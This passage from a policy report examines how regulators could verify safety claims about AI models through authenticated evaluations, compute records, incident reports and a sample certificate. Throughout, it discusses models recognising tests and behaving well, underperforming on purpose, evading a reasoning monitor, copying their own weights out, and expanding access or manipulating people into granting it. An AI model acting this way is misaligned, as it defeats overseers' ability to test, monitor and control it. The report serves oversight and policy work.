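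Unlike a chemical plant, a model can gain dangerous new equipment within seconds, when a customer connects a new tool. A clean check is therefore good evidence about the settings on that day but weaker evidence about the settings a week later, unless the system records every change. Mistakes can also give a model access that nobody intended, as the configuration error behind the Claude models' break-ins did. A company that publishes a model's weights loses all control over these limits.

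Apollo expects the limits to erode as companies find it profitable to give models more freedom. A more advanced model might also find ways to expand its own access, or manipulate people into granting it. Apollo calls the eventual danger a "state of vulnerability", in which a single malfunction could cause a very serious loss of control. It thinks a world completely safe from this is highly implausible and would be impossible to verify credibly. A lack of accidents so far would not be enough to verify it, because the conditions for one might already exist.

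### Proof that a stated test was run on a stated model

A developer could invent evaluation results or hand over those of a different model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues address a similar problem between states in their 2025 report *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. States might agree, for example, to deploy a powerful model widely only after evaluating its risks to international security and finding them manageable. Each state would then have to verify that the others had carried out the evaluations.

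A cryptographic fingerprint makes part of this possible. It is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file, and a change to even one of a model's weights produces a different string. Nobody can work out the weights from the fingerprint, so the developer can publish it safely. A test could then proceed as follows:

1. The developer publishes the fingerprint of the model, and the evaluator publishes one of the secret test questions.
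2. A computer that both sides trust loads the model and the questions, checks both fingerprints and runs the test.
3. The computer signs a record of the fingerprints, the settings and the results.
4. After release, the evaluator compares randomly chosen replies to customers with replies from a stored copy of the tested model.

If the computer and the signature are secure, the record proves that this model produced these results on this test. The comparison in the last step is less exact because the same weights can produce slightly different numbers on different chips. The evaluator has to tolerate small differences, which leaves some room for cheating.

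A genuine record can still mislead if the developer chose which one to show. Suppose a bad model has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test. A developer that ran the test 20 times in secret would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one pass:

> 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The evaluator therefore needs to control the questions or keep a record of every attempt.

The larger limitation is that an authentic result does not make the model safe. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is badly inclined, and that a well-inclined model always passes. Suppose also that the developer of a badly inclined model would fake a pass one time in five. The table gives the probability that the model is badly inclined after a pass:

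| Evidence | Bad models pass a real test 5% of the time | Bad models pass a real test 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Result might be fake | 2.6% | 9.6% |
| Result is proven authentic | 0.6% | 9.5% |

Proof of authenticity cuts the remaining risk by more than three-quarters when the test is good, but it adds almost nothing when a bad model can recognise the test and behave well. In that case the regulator needs a better test, and better cryptography would not help.

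### Verified computing use

Outsiders can detect the computation used to train a large model more easily than a change in the model's behaviour. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A modern AI chip might perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, so 10,000 chips would need about 29 days to reach that figure, while 100 would need about eight years. Evaluators could count the chips, measure their electricity use and compare the results with the developer's records, as inspectors compare a factory's purchases with its output.

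Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways for states to check how others use AI chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, and two on separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They thought these approaches could eventually work well together, but many of the technologies did not exist yet or had not been rigorously tested.

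Verified computing records could show that a declared data centre did not train a second large model in secret, and could help to check a pause or waiting period. They would not cover an undeclared data centre, and they are only a rough guide to capability. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules wrote them with about 5 to 15 companies in mind. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10²⁵-operation threshold within a few years, many of them no longer among the most advanced.

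Computing records are almost useless for detecting a change in propensity. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is:

> operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Suppose a developer retrains a model with 100 billion weights on 10 million tokens of examples, which could easily be enough to change its behaviour. This takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of the EU's figure. The 10,000 chips in the example could do that much work in under two seconds. Accounts accurate to within 1 per cent would reveal a major training run but not this retraining. Fingerprints could reveal it if the evaluator kept comparing the model in use with the one that passed.

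### Incident reports and investigations

Regulators can also require developers to report incidents after they happen. Under the EU Code, companies have two days to report that a model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. They have 10 days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment.

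The first report describes the harm, the chain of events and the model's part in them. Later reports must include the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. Companies must keep the records for at least five years. This evidence comes from real use, so it can reveal failures that no tester imagined. California has taken a similar approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as letting companies design their own safety practices while government bodies check what they disclose. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

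A low number of reported incidents can mean that a model is safe or that nobody noticed the failures. Suppose two companies each have 20 serious incidents in a year. If one detects and reports ten while the other detects and reports 18, the more careful company appears almost twice as dangerous. The EU's reporting deadlines also start only when a company becomes aware that its model was involved, so a company with poor monitoring has longer to report. The Code helps a little by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

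The Code also leaves the company to investigate its own incidents. An outside investigator with access to the logs would be more credible, as long as the rules settled in advance who could start an investigation and what the company had to hand over. The biological treaty's complaint procedures lack such rules, and the dispute over the Ukrainian laboratories showed how little the procedures can settle as a result. An investigation also comes too late to prevent the harms that regulators fear most. If a model attacks a hospital's computers, patients may die before an investigation can establish why it did so.

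### An example certificate

The imagined certificate at the beginning of this report promised that a model would try to disable its monitoring in fewer than one in 10,000 customer tasks. A certificate built only from checkable statements might instead read:

> 1. **Identity.** The evaluator compared 3,000 randomly chosen replies to customers with the stored copy of the model. None came from a different model.
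> 2. **Behaviour test.** The evaluator ran version 4 of the sabotage test on this model once, under the conditions in annex A. Reviewers found no attempt to disable monitoring in 30,000 runs. The evaluator does not estimate how often the model would attempt this in customers' work.
> 3. **Capability.** Two outside teams each had 20 working days to raise the model's score on the hacking test, and could retrain it. Their best score was 10 per cent, below the ceiling of 20 per cent.
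> 4. **Permissions.** The evaluator checked 300 randomly chosen customer set-ups. In all of them, the model needed a person's approval to make payments or change security settings.
> 5. **Computing.** Declared work accounted for 97 per cent of the capacity of the developer's declared data centres last quarter.
> 6. **Incidents.** The developer reported two serious incidents in the past six months. The evaluator searched the logs described in annex B and found no others.
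> 7. **Expiry.** The certificate lapses after six months, or earlier if the developer changes the model's weights, standing instructions or tools.

An evaluator could establish every line without determining the model's goals or predicting its behavior. A second evaluator with the same access could repeat most of the work.

The statements are still weaker than they may appear. The 3,000 matching replies show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than one reply in 1,000 comes from another model. The 300 checks support an upper limit of 1 per cent on set-ups without the required approval, so if the product has 20,000 customers, up to 200 of them might be letting the model make payments alone. In a data centre with 10,000 of the chips described earlier, the missing 3 per cent of computing capacity would be enough to retrain a model about 150,000 times on the scale in that example.

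Readers would most easily misread the certificate's line on the behaviour test. Thirty thousand clean runs would support a limit of one in 10,000 on the model's failure rate in use if customers' tasks were like the test and the model behaved the same way in both. The certificate doesn't state that limit because the evaluator can't verify those assumptions, but a buyer in a hurry might infer it anyway.

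A certificate like this would still be worth having, because it would make it hard to substitute a different model, hide a failed test or quietly give the model new powers. Similar checks on test environments might have caught the error that let Anthropic's models reach real systems. Evaluators could also organise their work around the certificate. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a similar approach, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims.

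### When useful models are dangerous by default

A capability ceiling helps only while the models below it are useful enough to satisfy customers. The skills that let a model find and repair a flaw in a company's software also help it attack someone else's. Singer and colleagues note that models have already found and exploited previously unknown software flaws. A ceiling low enough to prevent this might also rule out the best programming assistants, which companies would be very reluctant to give up.

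Limits on permissions have a similar drawback. A model that needs approval for every action is safer, but it saves its user little time. As models become more capable and companies give them more freedom, what they tend to do with it becomes important again. Anthropic already has to argue about misalignment as well as capability in its risk report, so the problem exists for at least some models.

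Defenders of the substitutes can reply that safeguards reduce how low the propensity has to be. If safeguards stop most attempts, the limit on attempts can be higher:

> permitted rate of attempts = permitted rate of harm ÷ share of attempts that succeed

Suppose a regulator will accept one successful act of sabotage in a million tasks. If there are no safeguards and every attempt would succeed, the developer would have to show that the model attempts sabotage less than once in a million tasks, which takes about three million tests with no attempt. If safeguards stop 99 per cent of attempts, the limit rises to one attempt in 10,000 tasks, and about 30,000 such tests are enough.

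Evaluators can estimate the share of attempts that succeed by instructing the model to get past the safeguards. This measures a capability, so they don't need to know whether the model would try without being told to. In Anthropic's test of this kind, Mythos 5.1 got past a monitor that could see its reasoning in about 17 per cent of attempts. If that rate applied here, the limit would be about six attempts in a million, and the developer would need around 500,000 clean tests. This is far more than 30,000 but a sixth of the number needed without the monitor.

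The calculation assumes that a model's spontaneous attempts are no harder to stop than the ones it makes on instruction. But a model might act only when it expected to succeed, and then the safeguards would stop far fewer than 83 per cent of its attempts. It could also deliberately do badly when evaluators told it to try. As models get better at evading safeguards, the share of attempts that succeed rises towards one, and the regulator needs almost the original three million tests.

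The reply is therefore strongest for harms that people can notice and repair, such as a deleted file or a mistaken payment. Safeguards can make these rare enough to tolerate without a very precise estimate of propensity. The reply is much weaker for a model that could take over its developer's computers or help to release a virus, because even one success might be unacceptable. A regulator who cannot get good evidence about such a model's propensity may have to restrict its use severely or refuse to certify it.
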